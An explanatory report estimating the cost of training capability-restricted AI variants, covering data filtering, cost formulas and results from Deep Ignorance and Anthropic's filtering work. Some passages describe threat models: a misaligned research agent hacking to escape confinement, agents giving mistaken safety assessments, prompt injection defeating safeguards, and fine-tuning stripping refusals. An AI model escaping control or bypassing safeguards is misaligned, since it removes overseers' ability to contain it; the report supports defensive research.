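# The Compute and Engineering Cost of Keeping Separate Capability-Restricted AI Models

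## What a restricted model lineage is

A restricted model lineage is a series of AI models that a developer deliberately keeps weak in a few dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or designing biological weapons, but strong at nearly everything else. The developer runs this series alongside its main one, and each time a better main model appears, it has to produce a new restricted model too or let the restricted series fall behind. Restricted models could serve customers who don't need the dangerous capabilities. They could also do research inside the company, above all on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend.

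Whether a developer can afford to keep a separate restricted model depends mostly on how it makes that model. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes enormous resources. Some methods of making a restricted version repeat most of that training, while others add a small amount of work at the end. The difference comes from the order in which a model acquires its abilities.

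### How a dangerous capability gets into a model

Developers build a large language model in stages, starting with pretraining, which usually takes longest. The developer gathers a very large corpus of web pages, code and scientific papers, and trains a neural network to predict each next fragment of text from what precedes it. What the network learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

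Many developers then add a shorter stage, called mid-training or annealing, in which the model continues the same prediction exercise on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. A subject filtered out of the earlier training data can enter the model at this stage. The model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, one of a family of open models for studying the removal of dangerous text, lists filtering at pretraining and filtering at annealing as separate choices.

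Post-training is everything after that. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as code that passes its tests. Over the past few years, a growing share of capability gains has come from this last stage.

Models acquire different dangerous capabilities at different stages of training. Biological weapons capability depends largely on knowledge, so most of it comes from virology papers in the pretraining corpus, and mid-training adds more if it includes extra science. Hacking ability is harder to tie to one stage, because some of it comes from text about software vulnerabilities but much of it is ordinary programming skill, which reinforcement learning on coding tasks improves long after pretraining. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*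 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) uses coding as its example of a skill that is valuable to legitimate users but can be misused in cyberattacks. It adds that researchers remain unsure how particular data and training dynamics produce new capabilities in large models.

That uncertainty directly affects the cost. If a model learns a capability throughout pretraining, the sure way to leave it out is to pretrain again without the data that teaches it. If the model learns it only in reinforcement learning, the developer can go back to the base model and repeat that stage with different tasks. Models probably learn hacking in both stages.

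### Variants, profiles and the difference from a refusal

The vocabulary comes from work on access control, the practice of giving each user only the abilities that user has a reason to have. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task, and a capability profile as a collection of capabilities. Formally, a developer divides the training data into one general core and several special subjects, and a profile is a list of the subjects to keep, which always includes the core. The retain set is the data for the special subjects a variant should keep, and the forget set is the data for those it should lack.

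With four special subjects, each either kept or dropped, there are sixteen possible profiles, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out in describing the same research for a general audience. (Anthropic develops the Claude models, and two of its researchers are among the paper's authors.)

A restricted variant is a model built to a profile that leaves out one or more dangerous capabilities. The unrestricted model is the developer's main model of the same generation. A lineage is a succession of restricted variants, each replacing the last and leaving out the same capabilities. For example, if version two lacks virology capability, version three must lack it too, even if the unrestricted model has become much better at virology in the meantime.

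Roland and colleagues consider models for different customers, such as one with virology capabilities for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and one without them for the general public. Serving many kinds of customer takes many capability profiles, and they judge that training a separate model for each would be prohibitively expensive at the frontier. A line of models for in-house research needs only one extra profile, so their judgment doesn't settle whether that line would be too expensive, though another frontier training run would still cost a lot.

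Companies already limit what their models will do, mostly by other means, such as refusal training and classifiers. Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic, which uses both, says that these layers "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model". A determined user may still find a prompt that gets past them. In developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, collected by Bengio and colleagues, attackers who had ten attempts at prompt injection, a way of slipping a model inputs that circumvent its safeguards, succeeded about half the time. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers and train the refusals away, whereas a stolen copy of a well-made restricted variant would be bad at the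 restricted subject.

The restriction applies only to the weights. A variant with a web browser can still read about a subject that its training left out, so a developer would want to limit its tools as well.

Anthropic has tried combining the two approaches. Its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, reposted as *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, describes a model with less hacking ability than Claude Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time. Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training and added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests. ITPro, a trade publication, concluded that Anthropic had actively toned the ability down, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. Opus 4.7 was less capable across the board, so it would have been somewhat worse at hacking than Mythos Preview even without any intervention.

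### Why use one for alignment research

Interest in a restricted model comes from the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes using AI agents for a growing share of this research as a leading proposal for dealing with AI far beyond human ability. An agent doing this work would write and run code and would probably have access to sensitive parts of the company's systems, often with nobody checking each step. If it turned out to have goals of its own, hacking would be the obvious way to escape its confinement. Knowledge of pathogens would add almost nothing to its research. So it looks attractive to remove its hacking ability and pathogen knowledge and keep its other capabilities.

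Restricting a model's capabilities addresses only part of the worry, because a variant that can't hack can still be wrong about alignment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go catastrophically wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, because much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and the agents could produce safety assessments that are compelling but mistaken.

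An early related idea is "STEM AI", which Evan Hubinger discussed in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The developer would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. The hope was that a model with no understanding of people would be much worse at deceiving them. But Hubinger observed that such a model "can't be used to do alignment work", because its safety depends on never thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. He also worried that powerful technology from a STEM AI could make advanced AI easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. A restricted variant for alignment research instead keeps the understanding of people and gives up some of the science.

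*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, which restricts goal-directedness. The paper divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. The aim is to keep the intelligence and design the training so that goals never emerge, leaving a system that draws inferences and explains what it observes. This restriction puts no subject off limits, so Scientist AI is related to the restricted variant but is not an instance of it.

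*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sorts the ways of avoiding hazardous capabilities by whether they limit a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence. Its example of low generality is a future self-driving car that drives better than any human but poses a negligible risk of escaping control, because driving is all it does. STEM AI and Scientist AI roughly fit this scheme, since STEM AI limits generality and Scientist AI limits autonomy. A restricted variant is limited far less than either. It lacks only a few named subjects, so it could remain useful for research but would also remain a powerful system that needs watching. The same document cautions that methods of this kind "are not always reliable or competitive in practical applications".

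*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, is the recent statement that comes closest to describing a restricted line for alignment research. Greenblatt and Stastny want the AI systems that take over safety research from people to be "as weak as possible on capabilities that might make undetected egregious misalignment more likely". They single out general-purpose opaque reasoning, meaning thought that a human overseer can't read. They would welcome uneven capabilities, with some narrow, useful skills far beyond human level. They also note that a less capable model does less damage if someone steals or misuses it, an argument that applies easily to hacking and weapons biology.

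Their profile has to include the ability to automate AI research and development, because aligning the next model is part of AI development. This conflicts with an essay on international AI projects from Forethought, another research organisation. The essay also favours limiting the most dangerous capabilities while encouraging the most helpful, but it ranks AI research and development as the most worrying capability, since automating it could make progress extremely fast. A developer can't follow both pieces of advice in one model. If it wants a model that can do alignment research, it has to leave that capability in, accept the risk, and remove only capabilities the research doesn't need.

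The abilities a restricted model needs may be hard to separate from those it is meant to lack. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that alignment research and general AI research are held back by much the same weaknesses, such as poor judgement on messy conceptual questions and unreliability where there is no right answer to check against. Improving a model at one therefore probably improves it at the other. The essay is about adding skills, while a restricted variant mostly removes them, so the argument has less force against leaving out virology. It has more force against leaving out hacking, which shares a lot with the programming that a research agent does all day. Anthropic concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can remove them cleanly. Where that is so, a restricted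 variant also loses some ability at its actual job.

### Five ways to make one, and a common test

Developers and researchers have five main methods to choose from.

- Filtered pretraining means removing documents or passages about the dangerous subject from the corpus and training a separate model on what remains.
- In branching, the developer trains one shared model, then splits it into variants and trains each further on different data.
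- Unlearning is further training of a finished model, meant to remove a capability that it already has.
- With distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher, and tries to pass on only the wanted abilities.
- Modular pretraining steers each dangerous subject into its own part of the network during a single training run, so that the developer can switch the part off afterwards.

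To compare the results, it helps to have a measure of how much a variant still has of a subject. Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio. They train a baseline model on all the data, fit a smooth curve to its error on each subject as training proceeds, and read off the point at which the baseline was exactly as good as the variant:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{baseline training compute needed to match the variant's score}}{\text{baseline training compute needed to reach its own final score}}$$

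A ratio of 1 on cybersecurity means the variant is as good at it as the fully trained baseline, and a ratio of 0.1 means it is as good as the baseline was after a tenth of its training. The ideal variant scores 1 or more on every capability it should keep and 0 on every capability it should lack.

A model may score low on a capability it still has. The relearning test checks for this with a short fine-tuning run on the subject that the developer removed. A short run restores a capability that was only hidden, but it teaches little to a model that really lacks it. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each variant on 512 passages from each forgotten subject, about half a million tokens (word fragments) in all, keep the version that scores best, and compute the ratio again. The test matters most for capabilities that a developer tries to suppress late in training. The abstract of *Deep Ignorance*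 reports that existing post-training safeguards struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

Whether a model passes the test depends on how much data and compute the test allows. Roland and colleagues say that half a million tokens represents a limited adversary, and that with much more data or compute, even a model that never saw the subject should partly learn it. The sensible standard is therefore whether the variant relearns the subject faster than a model trained on filtered data learns it. The test also measures only how well a model predicts text about a subject. Judging the danger takes other, more expensive tests of how well the model would carry out an actual intrusion or laboratory protocol.

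A developer that will train the unrestricted model anyway has two costs to estimate. The first is the marginal cost of one restricted variant, meaning what it adds in compute, engineering, testing and serving. The second is the cost of keeping the line current, since each new unrestricted model requires a refresh, in which the developer produces a new variant to match.

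## What one more frontier training run costs

The most direct way to get a restricted variant is to train the whole model again on data that leaves out the dangerous subjects. Most other methods try to avoid some of that expense, so the cost of one more full run is a useful baseline for comparing them. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models prohibitively costly at the frontier, citing a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues. But according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A run that looked too expensive to repeat on a 2023 budget may be affordable on a 2026 one.

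### Where the money goes

The "cost of training" a frontier model can mean the cost of the final training run or the much larger cost of developing the model. The final run produces the released model and includes pretraining and post-training. The full development cost also includes smaller-scale experiments, failed runs, models that are never released, and synthetic data, which is training text written by other models.

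The best public estimate of how much research and development (R&D) compute goes to final training runs is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts OpenAI's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion and the share for final runs at 9.6%. Aigazine, summarising the same estimate, gives about $400 million for the final run of GPT-4.5, $80 million for the other released models, and $4.5 billion for basic research, experimental runs and unreleased models. Epoch AI, an outside group, calculated these figures from press reports of OpenAI's total spending. The figure for final runs excludes "derisking runs", the experimental runs that prepare for a final run.

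Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, gave firmer numbers when they went public in January 2026, because they had to disclose their R&D compute spending in their listing documents. Using its own estimates of what each company's released models cost to train, Epoch AI calculated that final training runs made up 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of the company's estimated final-run spending went to a single model, Hailuo 02, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

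Staff are the other large expense. Epoch AI has also broken down the total spending of three companies, and the shares below are calculated from its figures.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, together with other costs | 15% | 23% |
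| Other | (counted with staff) | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is the least certain of the three because it is based on press reports of company projections from December 2025. None of these sources gives a separate figure for data generation, which is included in R&D compute along with the experiments.

Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus gives a more recent total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If final runs took the same share of that $5.93 billion as they did of the equivalent spending at the three companies above, they would have cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion over the half-year, spread across every model Anthropic trained for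 release. No public figure shows that the share is the same, so this estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude, but it suggests that one more full run of a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What a repeat run doesn't have to pay for

A developer that has just trained its unrestricted model already has the training code, the model's design, the cleaned corpus, the synthetic data and the reinforcement learning tasks. It also has the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as how far each step may move the weights. A large part of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute outside its final runs in 2024 went on developing things of this kind, which a developer can reuse in another training run.

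A second model costs more than a tenth as much as the first, because much of the exploratory spending paid for basic research or for other models, some of which came out later and some never. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the $4.5 billion went to GPT-4.5. This hardly matters to a developer deciding on a restricted variant, though, because it has already spent the exploratory money and only the additional cost matters to its decision.

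The old recipe will probably carry over very well to the new data if the filter removes little. In the main experiment by Roland and colleagues, text on the four special subjects together came to 1% of the size of the general corpus. They chose that proportion, so it isn't a measurement of the web, but specialist writing on virology is unlikely to be a large part of a frontier corpus either. Settings that suit a corpus should still work when 1% of it is removed. Removing text on hacking could be a bigger change if the filter also takes out a lot of ordinary code.

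Some evidence seems to point the other way. Epoch AI observes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (another name for Z.ai) still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, although companies behind the frontier ought to need fewer experiments because they can learn from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of better models. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that borrowed ideas don't remove the cost of experimenting. But a developer that repeats its own run has the exact code and the complete logs. MiniMax and Zhipu AI have only partial information from outside and want to build new models of their own, so their spending mostly shows that it is expensive to move knowledge between companies.

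Staff costs are lower too, since a repeat run doesn't need the whole research organisation behind the original. It still needs engineers to watch the run and deal with hardware faults, and a developer that trains both models at once needs them for both runs.

### Why the chips cost the same again

The computation itself gets no cheaper with practice. To train a model of the same size on nearly the same text, the chips have to do nearly the same number of operations. Epoch AI turns that number into dollars with assumptions about the speed and price of chips, and the relation amounts to this:

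$$\text{run cost} = \frac{\text{operations in the run}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses Nvidia H800 chips, which have a theoretical speed of about $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and cost $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. It also assumes that the run achieves 15% to 35% of that speed, a fraction called utilisation. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a pretraining run of $10^{25}$ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. At those prices, the $400 million estimate for GPT-4.5 would correspond to a run many times larger.

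Experience could improve only one quantity in the formula, utilisation. A team that has seen where the first run stalled might lose less time on the second. The gain is probably small, because developers already work to keep the hardware busy in a final run. They lose much more hardware time to waiting, debugging and failed jobs during experiments. Filtering also leaves less text to train on, but removing 1% of the corpus saves only about 1%, and nothing if the developer replaces it with other text.

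The second run also occupies a cluster, a large group of chips wired closely enough to train a single model, for weeks or months. A developer with only one cluster of the necessary size has to train the two models one after the other, so the restricted variant arrives a full run behind the unrestricted model. Training both at once requires owning or renting a second cluster of that size.

### What the chips would otherwise be doing

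The dollar price of a run leaves out part of its cost when the developer can't buy more chips at the usual rate, as was often the case in 2026. Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that the company had planned for about tenfold growth over the year but by spring was on course for as much as eightyfold. Customers complained of usage limits and outages, and Anthropic rented a data centre with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips from a competitor, SpaceXAI.

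When chips are this scarce, the cost of a restricted training run is the value of whatever it displaces. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so in principle the same capacity could instead go to customers, experiments or another training run.

Taking the compute from customers would be very expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers, or nearly $7 of revenue per dollar of compute. At that average, diverting $500 million of compute from customers would give up about $3.4 billion in revenue. That's close to a worst case, because the customers who lost service might bring in less revenue per dollar of compute, some of the revenue goes to partners who resell Claude, and hardware suited to training isn't always the hardware that serves users. Still, the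 opportunity cost can far exceed the rental price. For comparison, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company's first operating profit, in the second quarter of 2026, was close to $1 billion.

A developer would be more likely to take the chips from research, and the effect would depend on which research lost them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. At OpenAI in 2024, all final runs together took nearly 10% of R&D compute over the year. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different companies and periods, but a full repeat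 of a flagship run could plausibly use as much compute as an entire safety programme. A restricted variant for alignment research would then be hard to justify if its compute came from the safety teams' share, but taking it from the company's general research budget would be closer to a modest delay in everything else.

Planning ahead makes the problem smaller. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and short-term compute "typically carries a higher cost per unit". A company that decides a year early to train a restricted variant can include the chips in its contracts, rather than pay the higher price later or take compute from other work.

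Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Repeating a run the size of GPT-4.5's would take less than 1% of that. However, frontier runs have usually grown along with budgets. OpenAI historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI expects the growth to resume, and a repeat could then take a larger share of the budget.

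### The cost of one restricted variant

For a developer that trains the unrestricted model anyway, the marginal cost of a restricted variant in one generation is roughly

$$M = p\,C_{\text{pre}} + q\,C_{\text{post}} + F + T + S$$

- $M$ is the marginal cost.
- $C_{\text{pre}}$ is what the unrestricted model's final pretraining run cost in compute, including any mid-training, and $p$ is the share of it that the developer has to do again, from 0 to 1.
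- $C_{\text{post}}$ is the compute cost of the final post-training, and $q$ is the share of that which the developer repeats. Methods that add new training to a finished model, such as unlearning, can count it here as a small $q$.
- $F$ is filtering and labelling, the work of finding the dangerous text in the corpus.
- $T$ is testing, both for what the variant should lack and for what it should still do.
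- $S$ is the extra cost of serving a second model, over and above what the same requests would have cost on the unrestricted one.

The cost of engineers' time goes in whichever term they work on. When chips are scarce, the developer should price the compute in every term at what the chips would otherwise have earned, which may be well above the rental price. The formula leaves out the initial research needed to get a method working, so a company's first restricted variant will cost more than $M$.

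There are no public figures for these terms. No frontier developer has published what it cost to train the same model twice, or to train a restricted variant beside an unrestricted one. Anthropic's prospectus doesn't disclose how the company splits its compute between training, research and serving. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log the chip-hours, type, model and data of every workload, and publish totals from that log. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a company could also use it to add up what a restricted variant had cost.

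So the following example uses invented round numbers. Suppose the final pretraining run cost $400 million and the post-training $100 million, which together come close to the estimate for OpenAI's 2024 final runs. Let filtering cost $5 million, testing $15 million and extra serving $30 million. If the developer repeats everything, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, and

$$M = 400 + 100 + 5 + 15 + 30 = 550 \text{ million dollars}$$

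That is 11% of a $5 billion R&D compute budget. Nearly all of the cost is compute for the two training stages, so the choice of method, through $p$ and $q$, matters much more than the cost of the filter.

### What reinforcement learning does to the sum

The example assigns four-fifths of the training cost to pretraining. The remaining fifth was once a generous allowance for post-training, but for some models it is now much too small. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm of chip-industry analysts, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models through post-training alone, mostly with more reinforcement learning. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, as saying that post-training its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than pretraining the base model. According to the blog, other laboratories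 have discussed this shift only in general terms.

Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at a task, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% utilisation in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 10%, which falls within both ranges, the run of $10^{25}$ operations from before costs about $56 million instead of $22 million. If ordinary training and reinforcement learning used equal numbers of operations, reinforcement learning would then account for about 70% of their combined cost.

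Post-training adjusts the weights of one particular base model, so its marginal cost depends on whether the developer repeats any pretraining. Repeating even part of pretraining produces a base model with different weights, and the developer generally can't copy the old adjustments to it. The developer then has to run post-training again from the start, so $q$ is close to 1 whenever $p$ is above zero.

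The table keeps the training total at $500 million and the other three terms at $50 million, and changes only how the training total is split between the stages. All figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars.

| What the developer repeats | Post-training is 20% of the training bill | Post-training is 50% | Post-training is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of both stages | 550 | 550 | 550 |
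| Last tenth of pretraining, all post-training | 190 | 325 | 460 |
| Only the last tenth of post-training | 60 | 75 | 90 |

A full repeat costs the same in every column, but a shortcut that saves only on pretraining costs more as spending moves into reinforcement learning, rising from about a third of the cost of a full repeat in the left column to more than four-fifths in the right. The methods that stay cheap avoid repeating most of the post-training.

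The cost also depends on which capability is restricted. A developer that removes virology from pretraining has to pay again for a long course of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, even though that training taught the model no virology. A developer that wanted to remove only the hacking skill gained through reinforcement learning could keep $p$ at zero, but the model would keep whatever it had learned about software vulnerabilities from its pretraining corpus.

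Long-lived base models reduce the problem somewhat. If one base model serves for several releases, as SemiAnalysis describes at OpenAI, a developer could pretrain one filtered base model and build several restricted variants on it. It would incur $C_{\text{pre}}$ once and $C_{\text{post}}$ with every release.

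## Training a second model on filtered data

Filtered pretraining repeats all of the original training, including post-training, with the dangerous subjects removed from the text. In the cost formula, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, so the second model takes as much compute to train as the first.

Filtering requires a second training run only when a developer wants both an unrestricted model and a restricted one. A developer that wanted only a restricted model could filter the corpus before its main run, with little extra compute or engineering beyond the filter itself. Most frontier developers already do some filtering for safety, although *Deep Ignorance* noted in 2025 that none had published precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

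### Building the filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model by filtering its training data. The paper documents the filter from start to finish.

The forget set came from WMDP, a public benchmark that uses fairly harmless questions as stand-ins for knowledge useful in making weapons. WMDP supplied 24,453 papers on the sensitive topics and 66,360 on general biology, which served as examples of text to keep. Its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A developer that works with truly dangerous material may have to spend more, because few people have the expertise to label it.

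The team then built a keyword blocklist. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract technical terms from 15,231 of the sensitive papers and then check that each one was relevant. They also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology. That left 6,178 terms, including names of virus families and laboratory reagents. A simple program flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of them. This search runs on ordinary processors and costs almost nothing, and it immediately cleared about 92% of the 410 million pretraining documents.

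The blocklist caught 98% of the sensitive documents in a test set, but more than half of what it flagged there was harmless. So the team sent the flagged documents on to a classifier, the small language model ModernBERT-Large, which they had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Scientific papers look very different from most of the web, so the team had another model rewrite some of them as lecture transcripts, articles and exams. They also added documents on hacking, physics and law as examples of text the filter should keep. The classifier scores each chunk of a document, and the filter drops the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The team set the threshold low, at 0.0105, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting sensitive text through. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

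Anthropic has built a filter for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared several ways of finding such text, from matching names on a list to having Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model, apply a set of written rules. Sonnet did best on their test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines how much of the harmful text a classifier finds with how often its flags are right. Running Sonnet over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so Anthropic scanned the corpus with a far smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that scored 0.94.

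Chen and colleagues then combined the two, having Sonnet double-check what the small model had flagged. But models pretrained on the resulting text did slightly better on the weapons test than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which language models had written, were too unlike real pretraining data. Classifier scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a filter. A developer has to pretrain small models on the filtered text to find out whether the filter works, and the cost of those trial runs belongs in $F$, the filtering term of the cost formula.

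### Replacing the text and training again

Filtering shrinks the corpus, so a developer that wants a fair match for its unrestricted model has to make up for the removed text. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of text so that their filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. *Deep Ignorance* made slightly more than one pass over the remaining pretraining text.

They then trained several models with the same design and settings, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion tokens in annealing. The annealing data needs at least as much care as the web text, because about 30% of it came from academic sources, such as scientific papers and Wikipedia, and the blocklist flagged a slightly larger share of its documents than it did in the web text. When the team used the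 classifier on the annealing data, they replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the proportion of science about the same.

The experiments stop there because the team did no formal instruction tuning. A frontier developer would also have to screen its fine-tuning examples and synthetic data, which may come from a model that knows the forbidden subject. Reinforcement learning tasks are harder to screen. A keyword search can find a task that mentions a virus, but it can't identify the skill a model learns from solving a programming puzzle, so someone has to review the tasks by type and leave out those that reward breaking into systems.

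### What the filter costs and what the run costs

*Deep Ignorance* reports that one training run took $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ operations, while building and applying the most thorough version of the filter took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$, or 0.83% as many. About 70% of the filter's operations went to preparation, mostly having larger models write and label examples for the classifier. A developer does this preparation only once, whatever the size of the corpus. Running the classifier over the corpus took about 0.25% as many operations as training.

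Filtering looks more demanding when measured in chip time. The job ran for about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. If it held all of them throughout, it used 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 needed for a training run. The chips must have been idle for most of that time, since they averaged less than 5% of their speed in training. The 0.83% figure is therefore a fair account of the arithmetic but underestimates what a team might pay for its first attempt.

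Neither percentage applies to a frontier model. Every training token passes through the full model, so training cost grows with the size of both the model and the corpus. The classifier stays small, so filtering cost grows mainly with the corpus. The table shows the effect at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. The right-hand column uses the $400 million estimate for GPT-4.5's final training run, and assumes a corpus thirty times larger and the same filtering cost per token as in the research project.

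| | *Deep Ignorance* | Illustrative frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 550 billion tokens | 16.5 trillion tokens |
| Scanning it with the filter | about $5,800 | about $170,000 |
| One training run | about $31,000 | about $400 million |
| Filter as a share of the run | 18% | 0.04% |

The frontier run costs roughly 13,000 times as much as the research run, but its scan costs only thirty times as much as the research scan. The $5 million set aside for filtering in the earlier example would pay for the frontier scan almost thirty times over. A developer would probably spend much of that money on other things, such as expert labelling, a separate forget set for each subject, and trial runs. The trial runs can easily cost more than the filter. All the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* ran under a single $476,000 compute contract, about eighty times the cost of its scan.

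If the developer doubled everything it spent on filtering in the $550 million example, the restricted variant would cost only about 1% more.

### How much the filters removed

*Deep Ignorance* tested its models' knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP, which have four options each, so guessing scores 25%. It dropped the 32% of questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone, without seeing the question. It also used a cloze test, in which the model doesn't see the options side by side and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability. It used MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, to check general knowledge.

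| Filter | Weapons-related, multiple choice | Weapons-related, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist only, both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist only in pretraining, blocklist and classifier in annealing | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Blocklist and classifier, both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

On the cloze test, all three filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they scored about halfway between guessing and the unfiltered model. General knowledge barely declined, even though the blocklist removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and the team concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But the models are weak: the team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full set of questions, and other open models of similar size outperform them.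 The experiment shows that a filter can keep a weak model from learning a moderate amount of specialist knowledge.

Anthropic's result is more modest. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on code, prose, mathematics or general knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above guessing:

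$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

By that measure, two-thirds of the knowledge remained. Chen and colleagues could have set a stricter threshold, at some risk to the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology, which suffered most when the filter was too aggressive. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above random guessing, so the test had little room to show a difference.

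### Filtering words instead of documents

Both of these filters keep or drop whole documents. They may discard a long article's harmless text because of one dangerous paragraph, or keep a dangerous passage because the rest of the article is harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests filtering individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. About 23% of the documents in its corpus contained no medical tokens. The paper's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical.

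They tested two ways of hiding a token. In the first, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. The second also replaces the words with a blank marker, so the model never reads them. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text, which is close to the compute ratio described earlier. For the largest model, document filtering cut the effective compute spent on medicine about 30-fold, and the second kind of token filtering cut it more than 7,000-fold. The latter is a compute ratio of about 0.00014, far closer to the ideal of zero than document filtering achieved. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew.

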